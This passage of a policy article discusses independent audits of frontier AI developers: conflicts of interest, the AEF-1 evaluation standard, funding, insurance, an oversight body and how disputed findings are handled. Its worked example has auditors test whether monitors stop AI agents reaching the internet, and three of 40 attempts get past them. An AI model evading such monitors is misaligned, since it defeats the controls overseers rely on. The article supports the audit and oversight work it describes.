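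The last safeguard is a strict boundary between audits and other services, especially consulting. A firm that earns $500,000 from auditing a company and $5 million from advising it could lose both incomes by reporting an unwelcome finding. It might also have to criticise its own advice. The Accord contains no such boundary, so a company could hire an auditor that helped build its controls.

### The AEF-1 standard

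The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of AI evaluation organisations, wants the one-off contracts between developers and evaluators to meet a common minimum standard. Brundage and colleagues describe its standard, AEF-1, as the first for frontier AI evaluation.

Under AEF-1, payment may not depend on the result, and evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. They must be free to choose their own methods and measures, so a developer cannot make them just repeat its preferred test. The paper also says that an assessment that meets the standard should tell readers who did it, what it covered, how access was limited, and what restrictions applied to publication.

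Some current practice would fall short of even these modest requirements. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the work of four private red-teaming organisations without naming them, so readers cannot check their experience or ties to OpenAI. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports did much better because they described METR's access, its confidentiality agreement and Anthropic's right of veto.

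Disclosure is a limited remedy. A reader who learns that an evaluator gets 60% of its income from one developer knows to be careful, but not how much to discount the findings. AEF-1 is also a standard for evaluations, so an evaluator could follow it and still give no opinion on the developer's own safety claim. The standard would probably work best under the Accord as a minimum set of contract terms, which all six companies could adopt in a day.

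### Paying auditors some other way

Brundage and colleagues consider the ban on result-based fees insufficient because an auditor who wants next year's contract may still feel pressure to please the company. They prefer payment models that avoid direct dependence on the audited company, and they call for progress by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, they would require the auditor's funding to come from another source. The Accord's deadline for hiring auditors is the last day of 2026, and its December terms have each company hire its own.

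Alternatively, the six signatories could each pay $2 million a year into a common fund, whose managers would choose the auditors and commission six $2 million audits a year. The Gujarat experiment supports this kind of arrangement, although it did not test central payment on its own. The managers would need to come from outside the industry, because if the companies ran the fund, they would be choosing their auditors as a group.

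Insurers could also demand audits, because they lose money when a client's product causes harm. It is often unclear whether an ordinary business policy covers damage from AI. The paper asks governments to quickly approve or reject insurers' requests to exclude such damage, so that companies know which risks they carry themselves. But it expects insurance to work mainly for the everyday risks of using AI. Insurers have no record of past losses to price the risk that a new model helps someone create an epidemic, and no policy would cover the full cost.

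Government purchasing may be the most practical way to press AI developers in the United States to accept audits. Brundage and colleagues want agencies to require audits, at a stated level and by accredited auditors, before they buy AI for high-stakes work such as health and defence. The administration could use such contracts to enforce the Accord without waiting for Congress, because a company that skipped its audit would lose the sale. This would not affect developers that don't sell to the government, and officials who badly wanted a particular model might waive the rule.

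### Who would audit the auditors?

The United States had a similar argument about accounting after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had approved misleading accounts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body that sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI.

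The proposed nonprofit would set standards, subject to final government approval, and accredit auditors. It could fine them, withdraw their accreditation or refer serious cases to the authorities. It could also pay higher salaries than a government department, which matters because the companies under audit compete for the same people. Under the paper's proposal, a significant part of the nonprofit's board would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and more than one government could appoint members.

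The body's most valuable power would be to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, similar to the back-checks in Gujarat. It could also publish a live record of each developer's stated policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions. Anyone could then see if an auditor had left a developer after one year, which would at least prompt questions about the reason.

A body like this would take years to set up and would probably need a new law. In the meantime, the paper proposes that AI companies, investors, insurers and charities fund independent studies of audit quality, including whether two auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. It also proposes tiered accreditation, with a basic qualification and further ones in fields such as biosecurity. University researchers could train as auditors and earn extra income, which would increase the supply of auditors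 whose careers don't depend on the industry.

The paper's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, all of which could gain from such a system. Strict entry rules can also protect established firms from cheaper competitors. This interest is a good reason to have outsiders set the qualifications, but it does not make the rules wrong. Several of them, such as having a second auditor repeat the work, would be uncomfortable for auditors themselves.

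Auditors would also need some legal protection. A developer whose share price fell after a critical report might sue the auditor, and a small evaluator could go bankrupt defending itself. Brundage and colleagues support a limited "safe harbour" for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, but warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm. The FRONTIER Act's broad protection for licensed verifiers comes much closer to freeing auditors from that liability.

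### When the developer disputes a finding

Suppose a developer promises that its monitors will stop AI agents from reaching the internet during tests. An auditor stages 40 attempts, and the monitors miss three. The auditor reports a serious fault, but the developer replies that the attempts were unrealistic and asks the auditor to remove the finding.

| Arrangement | What happens to the dispute | Who can learn of it |
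|---|---|---|
| The Accord | The board committee hears from both and decides what the company must fix | The company |
| Federal review before release | The published terms do not say | Officials, if the fault comes up at all |
| AEF-1 | The auditor keeps its own method and discloses limits on publication | Readers of anything the auditor may publish |
| A common fund | The developer cannot punish the auditor by ending its contract | Depends on the fund's rules |
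| The paper's audit procedure | The developer's reply goes on record, and an arbitrator can settle the rest | The board, some regulators, and the public in summary |
| An oversight body | A second team can repeat the test | The body, and the public if it reports the result |

The Accord works better here than its lack of penalties might suggest. If the committee's directors are truly independent, they can overrule managers who want to suppress the finding, and they have promised to make sure the company fixes any issue. But the directors may not know enough to judge whether three failures in 40 are serious, and the people best placed to explain this work for the developer. The company could also accept the finding in private and replace the auditor the following year.

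The level of the audit would affect who wins. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the developer tells it, so it could not easily rebut a claim that the real monitors use different settings. An auditor at AAL-2 could compare the settings and read the logs. If the developer withheld the logs without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, treating the refusal as evidence against the developer.

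To give the developer a fair hearing, the paper's procedure would let it correct factual errors and supply missing evidence at set points, and the final record would include its objections where appropriate. The auditor would also have to confirm that the published summary was fair, which would prevent a developer from reporting that "the auditor tested our monitors 40 times" without giving the result.

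Developers need such a hearing because auditors can be wrong. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 controls have a serious fault, and an auditor detects 80% of the faults but also wrongly criticises 10% of the sound controls. It will report 40 real faults and 95 false ones, so about 70% of its reports will be mistaken. If a second auditor of the same quality checks those 135 reports, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first auditor's, it will confirm 32 real faults and about ten false ones, so roughly 77% of the confirmed reports will be right.

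The second auditor also dismisses eight real faults that the first auditor had found. A second check helps less if both auditors use the same methods, since they will tend to make the same mistakes. When a fault could lead to a catastrophe, reporting the auditors' disagreement would be safer than dropping every finding that one of them rejects.

None of these private arrangements would let the auditor stop a release. The European Commission can restrict a model, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend one in an emergency, but an American developer could otherwise release a model while the arbitrator was still reviewing the evidence. The six companies could address this in their minimum internal standards, due by 31 January 2027, by requiring that a model with a disputed serious fault stay unreleased until a second team has repeated the test.
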